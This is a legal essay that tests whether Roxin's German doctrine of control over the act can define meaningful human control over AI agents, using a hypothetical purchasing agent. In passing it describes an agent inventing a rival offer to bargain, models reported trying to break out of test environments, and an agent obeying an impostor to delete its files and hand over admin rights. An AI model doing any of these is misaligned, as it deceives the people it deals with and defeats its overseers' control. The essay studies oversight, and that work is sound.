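# Control over the act: a criminal law doctrine as a test of meaningful human control over AI agents

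## The two ideas: control over the act and meaningful human control

Control over the act (in German, *Tatherrschaft*) is a doctrine that German criminal lawyers use to decide who counts as the perpetrator when more than one person had a part in a crime. A person has control over the act if they control whether and how the offence happens. The doctrine is most useful when someone else physically carries out the offence. If a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison, tells her it is a painkiller, and she gives a patient the fatal injection, German lawyers treat the doctor as the killer.

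Meaningful human control is a newer idea and comes from arms control. It requires humans to have enough real influence over an autonomous system, and enough understanding of it, to answer for what it does. Campaigners brought the idea into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and writers on self-driving cars, medical software and other AI systems have since adopted it.

Both ideas concern people who get things done through someone or something else. German jurists have classified such cases for generations and have fairly exact criteria for them, even where they disagree. Supporters of meaningful human control agree on the phrase but much less on where its boundary lies. The German criteria might provide that boundary for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision.

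### Perpetrators, instigators and helpers

The core provision is § 25 of the German Criminal Code. Its first subsection reads, in English translation, "Whoever commits an offence themselves or through another incurs a penalty as an offender." Under the second subsection, people who commit an offence jointly are all offenders. The remaining parties are the instigator (§ 26), who intentionally induces another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, and the helper (§ 27), who intentionally assists with one. In *Die Beteiligungsformen (Teil 1)*, lecture notes for law students in Freiburg, Hefendehl (2024) distinguishes perpetrators, who commit their own offence, from participants, who take part in someone else's.

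Sentencing explains only part of this. Judges must reduce the penalty for a helper, but an instigator faces the same penalty as the perpetrator. The larger difference is that nobody can be an instigator or a helper unless another person commits a main offence, acting intentionally and unlawfully, though not necessarily with guilt.

In the syringe case, the nurse has no intent to kill, so she commits no intentional unlawful act and the doctor has nothing to instigate. The doctor did not give the injection either, so without a further rule both would escape conviction for an intentional killing. The words "through another" in § 25 supply that rule. Lawyers call this indirect perpetration, which means committing an offence through another person who serves as one's instrument. The one who steers from the background is called the person behind, and the one who carries out the act is called the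 person in front. Koch (2008) points out in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* that the legislature deliberately left open when someone acts "through another". Scholars and judges had to work that out.

A legal system can do without the distinction between perpetrators and accessories. Miśkiewicz and Vadokas (2024), in *Models of Criminal Liability of a Plurality of Perpetrators*, describe a model in which everyone who contributes to a crime is a perpetrator and the size of the contribution matters only for the sentence. German law comes close to that model for negligence, where carelessly causing the forbidden result is enough to make someone a perpetrator. The doctrine of control therefore distinguishes between the parties only in intentional crimes. This limits its usefulness for AI agents, since much of the harm people fear from them would come from careless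 deployment or supervision.

### From outward acts and inner attitudes to control

Older German theories defined the perpetrator by either the outward act or the state of mind. Under the formal-objective theory, the perpetrator is the person who performs the act that the statute describes, no matter who benefits. This test is easy to apply, but it does not count the doctor with the syringe as a perpetrator. Under the subjective theory, the perpetrator wills the act as their own, while a mere participant wills it as somebody else's. This makes the doctor a perpetrator but gives strange results in other cases. Miśkiewicz and Vadokas recount the "bathtub case", in which a woman drowned her sister's newborn child to spare the sister the stigma of a birth outside marriage. Germany's former supreme court, the Reichsgericht, held that she was an accomplice because she had acted only in the mother's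 interest, although she had personally done everything the offence required.

The doctrine of control combines the two approaches. It requires a person to have actual control over the course of events, with the knowledge and will that make this control their own. Jurists such as Hans Welzel had used the idea before Claus Roxin (1931–2025), later a professor in Göttingen and Munich, gave it the form that prevailed. Roxin's *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (2006), the eighth edition of a book first published in 1963, is the classic German treatment. Roxin made the perpetrator the "central figure" of the offence and treated instigators and helpers as peripheral. By that standard, the woman in the bathtub case is a perpetrator because she controlled whether the child died, and the doctor is one because nobody else knew what was in the syringe.

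German judges have only partly adopted the scholars' theory. The Federal Court of Justice still starts from the offender's will, but it now treats control over the act, or the will to have it, as one sign of that will, along with their interest in the result and the extent of their involvement. According to Miśkiewicz and Vadokas, the two approaches lead to the same outcome in most cases.

Roxin did not offer a formula for control. He rejected a fixed definition, and he also rejected a vague notion for judges to fill as they saw fit. He treated control as an "open concept": one describes the typical situations in which a person has it and adds guiding principles for the cases that the description leaves unsettled. The typical situations are these:

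- **Action control:** carrying out the act oneself, with or without a tool.
- **Will-domination:** coercing the person in front, or using someone unable to form a responsible will, such as a young child.
- **Knowledge-domination:** understanding and using a mistake of the person in front, as the doctor does.
- **Organizational control:** commanding an apparatus whose replaceable members reliably carry out orders, though each of them is fully responsible.
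- **Functional control:** sharing control with others, where each makes a contribution without which the joint plan fails.

In this list, "will-domination" covers only coercion and incapacity. Roxin's own term, *Willensherrschaft* (literally "domination of the will"), covers every way of controlling an act through another person, including exploiting that person's mistake and using an obedient organization. The narrower usage keeps those two separate because they raise different questions when a machine carries out the act.

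Control through another person has two conditions. The first is the responsibility principle, under which the person behind normally has no control over the act if the person in front is fully responsible. Someone who understands the act and is free to refuse it makes the decision, and whoever talked them into it is an instigator. Organizational control is the best-known exception, and scholars dispute how many others there should be. The second condition, as Koch notes, is that the person behind must know the facts that give them control. A colleague who passes on the poisoned syringe in good faith has no control over the killing.

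The International Criminal Court's pre-trial judges also relied on the doctrine to treat leaders as principals in the *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008) against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, two alleged militia leaders from eastern Congo. They reasoned that the highest authority in such an organization does more than give an order. Through control of the organization, that authority "essentially decides whether and how the crime would be committed", which is the closest the case law comes to a one-line test of control.

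Four years later, Van den Wyngaert (2012), a judge at the same court, agreed with Ngudjolo's acquittal but rejected the theory in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert*. She traced the theory mainly to German doctrine and to Roxin, and argued that a court with a universal mission should not rely on one national model. She also insisted that judges read criminal statutes strictly and that people be able to know in advance what conduct makes them liable. These two principles concern the punishment of individuals, so they have little force against using the criteria to design or audit a system. Her objection to relying on a single national model is harder to dismiss, because legal systems draw these lines in very different places. A definition of human control taken from German law therefore has to be justified on its merits.

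### Where meaningful human control came from

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human intervention. From 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 circulated reports and policy papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks with such weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, derives this demand from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

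A German criminal lawyer would find the second premise familiar. The person at the button performs the outward act, as does the nurse who gives the injection, but in both cases this is not enough to establish who had control.

Many governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons quickly embraced the phrase "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. Requiring human control still allows some autonomous functions in military systems, as long as people can control them. Diplomats without technical training could understand the idea. It also let them discuss what humans must do instead of continuing to argue about what "autonomy" means and how to classify machines.

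The phrase was easy to apply beyond weapons because other software shares the same features. It may act faster than a person can intervene, even its designers may be unable to explain a given output, and many people and organizations usually share in building and running it. Abbink and colleagues trace the phrase's use in automated driving, decision support and care robots. Much of this work is driven by the fear of a responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous system causes a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Abbink and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car did not brake in time and the operator on board did not step in. The courts held only the operator liable, while US safety investigators named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause.

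The phrase's own promoters partly accept the complaint that it has no definite content. Roff and Moyes write that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to show that the concept still needs a collective definition. They list as open questions whether the control applies to the technology or to the wider situation of its use, how much of it engineers can program into the machine, and whether there is a minimum threshold at all. They add that where the line falls will be a political decision. Eight years later, Abbink and colleagues still describe the precise meaning as an open question, and they edited a handbook on the subject without trying to settle it.

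The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped states that disagreed about weapons keep talking, but it makes it hard to check whether a particular person controls a particular system. Roff and Moyes name the elements that increase control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the context; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. But these are matters of degree, and the list does not specify how much of each is enough or whether more of one can make up for too little of another. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, chiefly "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires its conduct to lead back to a person who understands it.

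### The proposal

The doctrine of control over the act suggests another way to fill the gap. *A human controls an AI agent if a person in the agent's place would count as that human's instrument.* Nobody appears to have fully developed this into a definition of control. Most lawyers who apply the doctrine to AI want to know who is liable, and each inference from their conclusions about liability to a conclusion about control needs its own defence.

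A company might use an AI agent for purchasing. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates with them and pays them from the company's account. One employee is its overseer, the person assigned to supervise the agent and able, at least formally, to approve, correct or stop it. She tells the agent what the company needs, by when and up to what price. The agent reports to her as it works, and she can step in before money leaves the account.

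To apply the proposal, we replace the agent with a human buyer who has the same instructions, information, account access and freedom to refuse. In this example, the purchase is an offence because the overseer knows the goods are stolen. If the buyer believes the goods are legitimate, the buyer is in the nurse's position, and the overseer controls the purchase through the buyer's mistake. If the buyer also knows the goods are stolen and could refuse, the buyer is fully responsible and the overseer is at most an instigator.

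The proposal's test for control is stricter than everyday usage, unless organizational control or some other exception applies. Most managers would say they control the work of a willing and well-informed subordinate, but under the responsibility principle such a subordinate, even an obedient one, does not normally count as an instrument.

The comparison also depends on what the imagined buyer takes over from the agent. German courts cannot convict an AI agent. If the buyer took over that immunity too, the buyer would resemble a child under fourteen, whom § 19 of the Criminal Code treats as acting without guilt, however much the child understands. Every human who set an agent going would then count as controlling it, whether attentive or absent, and the test would be useless. So the buyer must take over the agent's situation but not its legal status. Using an imagined person also avoids the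 question of whether a machine can itself be an intermediary under § 25. Teichmann (2026) denies that it can in *Mittelbare Täterschaft durch kompromittierte Systeme*.

### Who has control and who is punished

Most purchases are lawful. If the overseer orders ordinary valves from an honest supplier, there is nothing to punish, but we can still ask whether she controlled the purchase. The proposal therefore has to replace the criminal lawyer's term "offence" with "act".

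People can also be punished without having had control over the act. An instigator faces the perpetrator's full penalty although someone else made the decision. Crimes of omission are a more awkward case for AI. For these crimes, Roxin identified the perpetrator by a duty to prevent the harm instead of by control, and he did not accept that merely being able to intervene amounts to control. In many arrangements that companies describe as human oversight, the overseer's only power seems to be a stop button. An overseer who fails to press it might be liable for breach of duty without having had control over the act in Roxin's sense.

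Abbink and colleagues give a general reason for keeping the questions apart. Lawyers attach consequences to control, and they cannot declare somebody to be in control merely because they want somebody to hold accountable. They need criteria that do not depend on the result. Roff and Moyes's list fits this rule badly because it includes accountability as an element. Still, Abbink and colleagues accept that legal principles may guide the choice of criteria in a new field, and a definition drawn from criminal law relies on this exception.

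It is disputed whether the German doctrine meets the same standard. *Perpetratorship and Participation as Action Wrong Types*, a German book on the theory of perpetration, criticizes it for wavering between "de facto control and normative responsibility". If the criticism is right, some findings of control are really findings of responsibility. In those cases the proposal would be circular. It would hold the overseer responsible for the purchase because she controlled it, but lawyers would say she controlled it because they think she should be responsible.

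## Whether an AI agent is a tool or an intermediary

Before raising any worry about circular reasoning, many criminal lawyers would object that indirect perpetration requires another person, and an AI agent is not one. On this view, someone who commits a crime with software commits it directly, as a burglar does with a crowbar. If that is right, the criteria for controlling an offence through somebody else do not apply to a human who works with a machine. Action control would be the only one of Roxin's typical situations left for a single user with a single agent.

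### Why "another" has to be a person

Teichmann sets out this objection in detail, though his subject is cyberattacks and he discusses adaptive software only at the end. In his typical case, an attacker orders a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to flood a company's server with traffic until the server fails. Teichmann thinks it is a mistake to treat the hijacked computers as the people in front and the attacker as the person behind, even though the attacker is far away and the attack comes from many places at once.

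He starts with the wording of § 25, which separates committing an offence oneself from committing it "through another". On the widely held reading, "another" means another human being. The distinction depends on that reading, because if every result that someone brings about from a distance counted as committed "through another", the second category would absorb the first, and people who use tools would no longer be treated separately.

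The person behind is punished as a perpetrator because the person in front has a deficit that puts the person behind in a superior position. Causing the outcome is not enough, since an instigator does that too. In Teichmann's list of classic deficits, the person in front may lack intent because of a mistake, be incapable of guilt or have an excuse, act under coercion, or lack something the offence itself requires, such as a special duty or a particular purpose. A bot has none of these deficits. It executes commands without deciding anything, so nobody can mislead or coerce it, and it has no legal duties to breach. The nurse with the poisoned syringe is mistaken because she could have known the truth, which a hijacked router could not.

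Even in borderline cases, the intermediary is a person. Some jurists say that the victim of a trap, such as someone who opens a rigged parcel, acts as the attacker's intermediary in harming themselves. This stretches the concept a long way, but a human being still completes the offence by a voluntary act.

Teichmann argues that reading "another" to include a machine would violate the ban on analogy in German criminal law. German lawyers derive this ban from Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, under which the state may punish an act only if a statute made it punishable beforehand. Judges may interpret the words of a criminal statute, but they may not extend it, to the defendant's disadvantage, to similar cases that the words do not cover.

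Defenders of the botnet comparison can reply that steering is what matters, and that the attacker steers the bots just as an adult might steer a young child. Teichmann agrees that the attacker steers them. But direct perpetrators can also act from a distance, for instance by sabotaging a system over a network. If steering were enough, he argues, the second category would be unnecessary, because steering is what makes the user of a technical tool a direct perpetrator. He also fears that the looser reading would make it easier to label whoever wrote the malware or supplied the infrastructure a perpetrator of later attacks, even if that person did nothing in the attack at issue. He sees no gap in the law to fill, since the legislature has already made certain preparations for such attacks separate offences.

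The choice of category also affects when an attempt begins. With human intermediaries, one moment jurists discuss is when the person behind them releases them to act. Software has no equivalent, because no other person goes on to make a decision. Teichmann looks instead at how close the danger is. With a botnet, the attempt begins when the attacker starts flooding a particular target, and setting up the network is only preparation. With ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, the attempt begins when the encryption routine runs, or at the last step needed to make it run.

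### Four questions for classifying an attack

Teichmann turns the argument into a working scheme for lawyers who have to classify a digital attack:

- **Did a human intermediary do something that matters for the offence?** If so, lawyers should consider indirect perpetration, or instigation and assistance.
- **Did a technical process bring about the offence without a human intermediary?** Then the attacker is normally a direct perpetrator using a tool.
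- **Did the attacker use a human organization with replaceable members?** Only then, and with reservations, can organizational control come into question.
- **Did the attack have further effects that the attacker did not control?** Lawyers should deal with these through the rules on attribution and intent, and leave the form of perpetration as it is.

Under the attribution rules in the last question, a harm counts against a person if the danger they created came true, but not if the harm came about through an atypical course of events.

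Under this scheme, someone who rents a botnet, chooses the target and duration, and starts the attack is a direct perpetrator. An attacker who instead tricks an employee into running a script that deletes the company's data can be an indirect perpetrator, because the person who runs the script is a human acting by mistake.

Under this scheme, the overseer in the purchasing example commits the offence through another if she has an unsuspecting human buyer pay for the stolen goods, but commits it herself if she has the AI agent pay for them. Her actions and knowledge are the same in both cases, and she is a perpetrator in both.

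### The same dispute in international criminal law

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, considers whether the last words allow the article to cover crimes committed through an autonomous weapon, which is never criminally responsible. He concludes that they do not, because an AI system is not a person, or at least not yet: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." He thinks the point matters little, since the human is a perpetrator on either view.

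In one of Coco's scenarios, the answer can depend on more than the nature of the machine. A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. Unaware of this, the enemy forces deploy the system, and it strikes civilians. Coco regards the specialist as a direct perpetrator who uses the weapon much as one pulls a trigger. He notes that Marco Sassoli, a scholar of the law of war, classes this kind of case as indirect perpetration. Teichmann's first question gives some support to Sassoli's answer, although for a different reason. The soldiers who deploy the system are human beings acting under a mistake that the specialist relied on. A lawyer could therefore find a human intermediary while still treating the weapon as a tool.

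The law of war has a parallel debate. *El uso de las armas autónomas* (García Alfaraz, 2025) reports that the law classes autonomous weapons as weapons, not combatants, but that there is also support for treating them as combatants, on the ground that they make decisions without human control.

### Innocent agents and "actants"

Coco places Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, Jens David Ohlin, Elliot Winter, and Sassoli again on the other side. He says they favour indirect perpetration and liken the AI system to an innocent agent or a similar instrument. In common law, an innocent agent is a person who carries out a crime for another without the required guilty mind or capacity. The comparison is attractive because an AI system, on the usual view, has no guilty mind.

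A court that calls the nurse innocent has found that she did not know what was in the syringe. A court would find nothing out by calling a machine innocent in this sense, because no machine has a guilty mind, and neither does a crowbar. As a definition of control, the comparison would therefore fail for the same reason as an imagined buyer with the agent's immunity from conviction, which is that it would cover everyone who set a machine going.

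The Chilean criminal lawyer Roberto Navarro-Dolmestch (2025) argues in *Sobre una adecuación del derecho penal ante los conflictos* that modern criminal law recognizes only subjects, who commit offences, and objects, which subjects use. A gun is an object because it is only a potential danger until someone fires it. AI systems fit this category badly because they can operate without a human handling them and have some ability, though a limited one, to weigh up courses of action and select one. He refuses to make them subjects because he thinks that applying criminal law to machines would degrade human dignity. Instead, he proposes a third category between the two, *actuantes*, or "actants".

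Navarro-Dolmestch's example is a smart gun that a person holds but that itself determines when to fire. If it kills someone, he thinks existing law has no satisfactory way to decide whether the person or the gun was the killer, as long as the gun must be either a thing or a person. He suggests that the third category would allow lawyers to discuss extending indirect perpetration to cases in which the instrument is an intelligent machine. In a companion article, *Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal* (2025), he supports applying indirect perpetration to a person who uses the technical capacities of an AI device. At least one other scholar, the Peruvian Ramos-Zaga, supports the third category, in *A Insuficiência do Modelo Sujeito Objeto no Direito Penal Contemporâneo*.

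Teichmann's scheme can cover the smart gun without a new category. If the holder points the gun at an enemy and expects it to fire at the best moment, the killing goes according to plan and the gun is a tool with an unusual trigger. If it shoots a passer-by instead, lawyers have to ask whether the holder created and accepted that danger. Navarro-Dolmestch himself quotes the legal scholar Mark Dsouza for the view that a tool remains a tool even when its user cannot fully predict it.

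He also limits his category so that it rarely applies to indirect perpetration. A system designed for an unlawful purpose remains an object, he writes, like a dog trained to attack people, and so does a system that a person deliberately uses to commit a crime. But an indirect perpetrator has to intend the crime, and under these limits most people with that intent would be using an object, which would make them direct perpetrators. The category is more helpful for describing cases where a system with a lawful purpose does something that nobody planned.

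In any case, if Article 103(2) bars German judges from stretching "another" to cover machines, a scholarly proposal to give the machines a new name would not allow them to do so, and the legislature would have to change the law.

### Action control, before and after the start

If the agent is a tool, its user can have action control, just like someone who stabs a victim or fires a gun. In digital attacks, according to Teichmann, the attacker exercises this control by sending the commands and starting the process. What then happens on the target system is part of a course of events that the attacker controls. Under this account, a prosecutor must name a concrete human act, such as releasing the malware or configuring the flood attack, rather than rely on someone's general importance in the background.

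Teichmann then distinguishes steering such a process beforehand, by setting it up and fixing its parameters, from steering it afterwards, which means being able to stop or adjust it while it runs. An attacker who directs a botnet can often do both, choosing the target in advance and then changing the volume of traffic or calling off the attack. With ransomware, he sees the attacker's control mainly in what follows the encryption, because whoever holds the key can decide how long the damage lasts. The power to stop also matters legally in its own right, because the German rules on withdrawal from an attempt consider whether the offender prevented the result or made a serious effort to do so.

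"Set and forget" code removes the second kind of steering. Suppose a programmer who is about to lose his job leaves a script on the company's server that will delete the payroll records on the first of the month, and he cannot recall it. Teichmann argues that he is still a direct perpetrator if he created the danger as planned and at least accepted that the result would follow. The lack of live control can matter when events go beyond the plan, for example when a worm spreads faster than its author expected, but it does not make the programmer an indirect perpetrator who acts through the code.

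This is convincing as an account of control as well as of liability. The programmer decided whether the records would disappear, which ones, when and how, and left nothing for anyone or anything else to decide. It follows, though Teichmann does not draw this conclusion, that a person can control an automated act without being able to stop it. Roff and Moyes count a timely chance to intervene among the elements of human control over weapons, but control over a fixed script can be complete without one. Roxin did not accept that merely being able to intervene amounts to control. These points suggest that a person can control an act solely by steering it beforehand, but not solely by steering it afterwards.

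That result depends on the code doing only what its author laid down. *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (Gleß and Weigend, 2014), an early German treatment of the subject, distinguishes three kinds of system by how much the developer fixes in advance. With a pocket calculator, the developer determines both what goes in and what happens to it. A robotic lawnmower takes in varied data from its surroundings but processes them by unchangeable rules. A learning system interprets what it takes in, reacts to it, and stores it for use in later decisions. The developer of a driverless car cannot predict with certainty how it will behave in a given situation or fully reconstruct its individual decisions afterwards. It may take a series of accidents to discover that the car misses right-of-way signs in a certain light. Such machines are valuable because they can carry out a task in situations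 nobody planned for, and Gleß and Weigend describe the lack of control as the reverse side of that ability.

The purchasing agent belongs with the learning systems. Suppose now that the overseer can no longer step in once the agent has started. Following its usual instructions, the agent finds a valve supplier, invents a cheaper offer from a competitor to push the price down, and pays. The instructions neither required nor prohibited the lie.

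Like the programmer, she started a process that she could not call back. She controlled whether the company would try to buy valves and the most it would pay. But she did not settle how the agent would negotiate, and nothing she did beforehand determined that it would lie. Later steering would have mattered here in a way that it does not for the script. A stop button on fixed code only lets its author reconsider, but when an agent chooses its own means, the overseer can settle the questions her instructions left open only by steering it later.

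She could try to close the gap with better instructions, starting with a ban on false statements. Gleß and Weigend illustrate how such rules can fall short with Google's autocomplete function. If it were told never to complete a certain woman's name with "prostitution" or "escort service", it would not necessarily infer that "callgirl" was also forbidden. Today's language models are much better at such inferences, but an overseer who had to foresee and rule on every possible means would be doing much of the work the company bought the agent to do.

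Teichmann discusses software of this kind, such as attack routines that select their own targets or acquire further access rights on their own. He warns against treating software as a quasi-person because it has become more autonomous. In his view, lawyers should instead ask more carefully whether the danger the attacker created has come true or events took an untypical course, and whether the attacker's intent extended that far. If it did not, only a negligence offence may remain. Negligence is also prominent in the recent German literature. Kızılırmak's (2025) Würzburg doctoral thesis, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on the negligence of the person behind the machine, although, according to its preface, "at the heart of liability lies control".

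This division of labour may be sensible for criminal lawyers, but it is disappointing as a way to define control. In the case of the invented offer, we could use the attribution and negligence rules to decide whether the overseer should have foreseen the lie and guarded against it, but not whether she controlled it. The tool account gives a clear answer for the payroll script, but once the agent makes choices that its user left open, the account relies on rules designed for a different question.

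### How far the objection reaches

Teichmann's argument is persuasive as a reading of § 25, and the proposal does not require German judges to depart from it. The ban on analogy protects people from punishment that no statute announced. A company that defines control in its internal procedures and an engineer who audits a system against that definition do not punish anyone, so both are free to reason by analogy, as the proposal openly does. The ban would apply if a prosecutor argued in court that an overseer who met the definition must therefore be an indirect perpetrator. A legislature that wanted to attach penalties to the definition would have to put it into a statute.

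The missing deficit is a more serious problem, because it does not depend on punishment. The criteria for indirect perpetration explain how a decision that would normally belong to one person comes to belong to another. The nurse would ordinarily decide for herself whether to kill a patient, but the doctor's lie takes that decision away from her and makes it the doctor's. If an AI agent has no will and no knowledge, it has no decision to take away, and "domination" would not describe anything the person behind it does.

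Treating every agent as a tool would also remove the proposal's limit on control. Between human beings, the responsibility principle means that control normally ends where the person in front is fully responsible. A tool is never responsible, so a human who deliberately starts an agent would have control however independently it then operates, until the outcome is so unusual that the attribution rules exclude it. The choice between tool and intermediary matters a good deal for a definition of control, because the two categories limit control differently, even if Coco can say that it hardly matters for finding a perpetrator, since both categories lead to one.

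A defender of the proposal can answer that the criteria can be applied without deciding whether the agent believes or wants anything. In the syringe case, the nurse had false information about the contents, her action depended on it, and the doctor knew both facts. Similarly, a purchasing agent's records may contain a false delivery note, the agent may pay only because of that note, and somebody in the company may know this. One can also test whether the agent would have refused an instruction, by giving it that instruction under realistic conditions.

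This answer has a drawback. The nurse's mistake explains both who made the decision and why it is fair to blame the doctor instead of her. With an AI agent, there is no person in the nurse's position to excuse, so the "mistake" is only a fact about which information produced which action and who knew about it. That may be enough to identify who made the decision, which is nearly all a definition of control needs, but it does not justify blame. A finding of liability would therefore need further argument.

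Teichmann's warning about treating software as a person also applies to the evaluator making the comparison, who can easily give the imagined buyer ordinary human habits. For example, a human buyer might hesitate at a suspiciously low price, while the agent might treat it as a success. The evaluator therefore has to base the buyer's information, options and responses on what the agent actually had and did, not on how a sensible employee would have understood the situation.

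The objection therefore succeeds for fixed code. Comparing a payroll script to a clerk adds nothing, because the programmer settled everything in advance and action control describes his position completely. The comparison with a person becomes useful when a system makes choices that its user left open. The same agent can carry out fixed instructions in one act and make such choices in another. If the purchasing agent transfers exactly the sum the overseer entered to the account she specified, it is a tool for that payment. When it selects the supplier and works out how to bargain, it makes choices she left open, and action control alone no longer shows whether those choices were hers. The question must therefore be answered separately for each act rather than once for the whole system.

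## Will-domination: deciding whether and how the agent acts

An agent's choices might count as its overseer's even where she left them open. Criminal law treats one person's choices as another's in cases of will-domination. The person in front knows what they are doing but cannot make a responsible decision about the act, and the person behind uses this to decide whether and how it happens. The person in front may be unable to decide responsibly because of a threat so severe that the law excuses giving in, or because of their youth or a mental disorder.

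### Threats, children and mental disorder

In Koch's example of coercion, A holds a pistol to B and makes him smash C's window. B acts intentionally and unlawfully, so A could in principle be an instigator. But § 35 of the Criminal Code excuses anyone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to the life, limb or liberty of themselves, a relative or someone close to them, if there is no other way to avert it. B therefore acts without guilt, the decision to smash the window counts as A's, and A is the perpetrator.

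Scholars disagree about weaker threats. In another of Koch's cases, a man tells his lover that he will leave her unless she kills her husband, and she gives in. Most scholars, including Koch, treat the man as an instigator, because § 35 does not excuse her and she remains responsible for her decision. Some writers would treat him as a perpetrator in cases that nearly qualify for the excuse. Others would do so for any unlawful threat that meets the definition of coercion in § 240. They argue that the man in fact has power over her, and that her legal duty to resist him does not change this. Koch replies that the legislature set the limit in § 35 and that any other limit would be uncertain.

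This threshold excludes most of the pressure people face at work. Koch describes a butcher who holds a knife to his apprentice and forces him to eat a piece of uncleaned intestine, which makes him retch. The butcher causes bodily harm through the apprentice's own action. If he had only threatened to dismiss the apprentice, he would be guilty of coercion but would not have had control over the act.

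Persuading or paying someone to act does not amount to will-domination either. Under the responsibility principle, a manager who talks a buyer into paying for stolen valves, or promises him a bonus for it, is an instigator, however certain it was that the buyer would agree. A hostage who kills under threat is an instrument, but a well-paid contract killer is not, even though he may be more dependable.

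Controlling the act of a child or a person with a severe mental disorder doesn't require a threat. Koch's example is a headmaster who hands an eleven-year-old pupil her marked test with the answers and tells her to correct it, so that he can give her a better grade. He commits forgery through her, because § 19 rules out guilt at her age. Guilt is also ruled out under § 20 for people whose mental disorder leaves them unable to understand that an act is wrong or to act on that understanding. Koch discusses these cases under knowledge-domination, but they fit will-domination at least as well, since some people covered by § 20 understand what they are doing.

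A minority of scholars would treat the adult as an instigator if the particular child understood that the act was wrong. Most reject this for children under fourteen, for the sake of legal certainty, but apply a similar test to older juveniles. For AI agents, only a case-by-case test could work, since a blanket rule would again count everyone who starts an agent as controlling it. But under a case-by-case test, the better an agent recognizes stolen goods and refuses to buy them, the more it resembles a responsible person, and the less its overseer controls it by the doctrine's standard.

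### Three conditions for an agent

Will-domination suggests three conditions for human control over an agent:

- **Goal and limits:** the human sets what the agent is to achieve and what it may not do on the way.
- **Stopping and correcting:** the human can stop or change the action before harm occurs.
- **Yielding:** the agent gives way when the human tells it to.

In a 2021 resolution that García Alfaraz quotes, the European Parliament similarly called for humans to have the means to correct, halt or disable military AI that behaves unexpectedly. The German doctrine only partly supports each condition.

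Setting the goal cannot be enough for control over the act, because instigators do that too. The man who demanded the husband's death set the goal completely. If A forces B at gunpoint to smash a shop window and B then pockets a watch from the display, A's threat explains the broken window but not the theft, and A has no control over the theft. In the same way, an overseer does not control everything an agent does in pursuit of her goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example in its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents. The models never stopped trying to solve the exercises that staff had set, and in some cases they tried to stop the task, yet Anthropic judged their actions to be misaligned.

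The gunman is a perpetrator because he controls the act through his threat, not because he can usually call off the crime by lowering the gun. An accident recounted in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) shows the difference between being able to stop something and controlling it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator, but nobody would say they controlled the accident.

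For choices that an agent makes after it starts, however, control requires the power to stop or correct the agent in time. Suppose the overseer of the purchasing agent has a stop button, but payments clear two seconds after the agent orders them. The button works during the afternoon the agent spends comparing suppliers and bargaining, so she can steer that work. But nobody can reliably notice a payment order, read it, see what is wrong and press the button within two seconds. She therefore controls the payment only if she has already fixed the payee and the amount. A refund the next day would repair the loss but would not give her control over the act.

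The EU's AI Act requires that overseers can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". As Perez points out, the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and a stop even seconds late may come after the harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, no person or mechanism stopped the system. With agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. The 80% may be too high as a general estimate, since harms prevented in time are less likely to enter an incident database.

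The company could solve the two-second problem by holding each payment until the overseer approves it. She would then decide whether it happens, if she knows enough to judge it. The company could also use an automatic check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors models for attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar check would be fast enough for payments, but it would apply a standard that somebody chose beforehand. The overseer would learn of a payment only after the check blocked it.

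Yielding comes closest to will-domination, because the gunman gets his way by making B give in. Between people, though, giving in is not enough to establish will-domination. On the majority view, a buyer who obeys but could refuse is still responsible for the deals he completes. An agent that could refuse would be in a similar position.

The writers who treat any unlawful threat as sufficient offer a more usable model for agents, because they look at who actually has more power. Koch's objections to them concern the wording of a penal statute and courts' need for certainty. A company that defines control for its own purposes could set a different threshold and check it with tests. But if obedience counts as control whenever the subordinate would have stopped if told to, managers also control their willing human staff, and the definition loses the sharp limit that made the German doctrine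 attractive.

Staff can also stop an agent that does not yield. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the program that turns the output into actions. Staff can close an account or revoke a password in that program, whatever the model produces. The criminal law parallel is physical force. If A shoves B through a window, B does not act, and A has broken the window himself. But closing an account can only prevent purchases. An overseer who wants the agent to buy different valves, or to bargain honestly, still needs it to follow her correction.

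An agent must also yield to the right person. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Because the agent obeyed the stranger, its owner had no control over it.

### How often agents stop when told to

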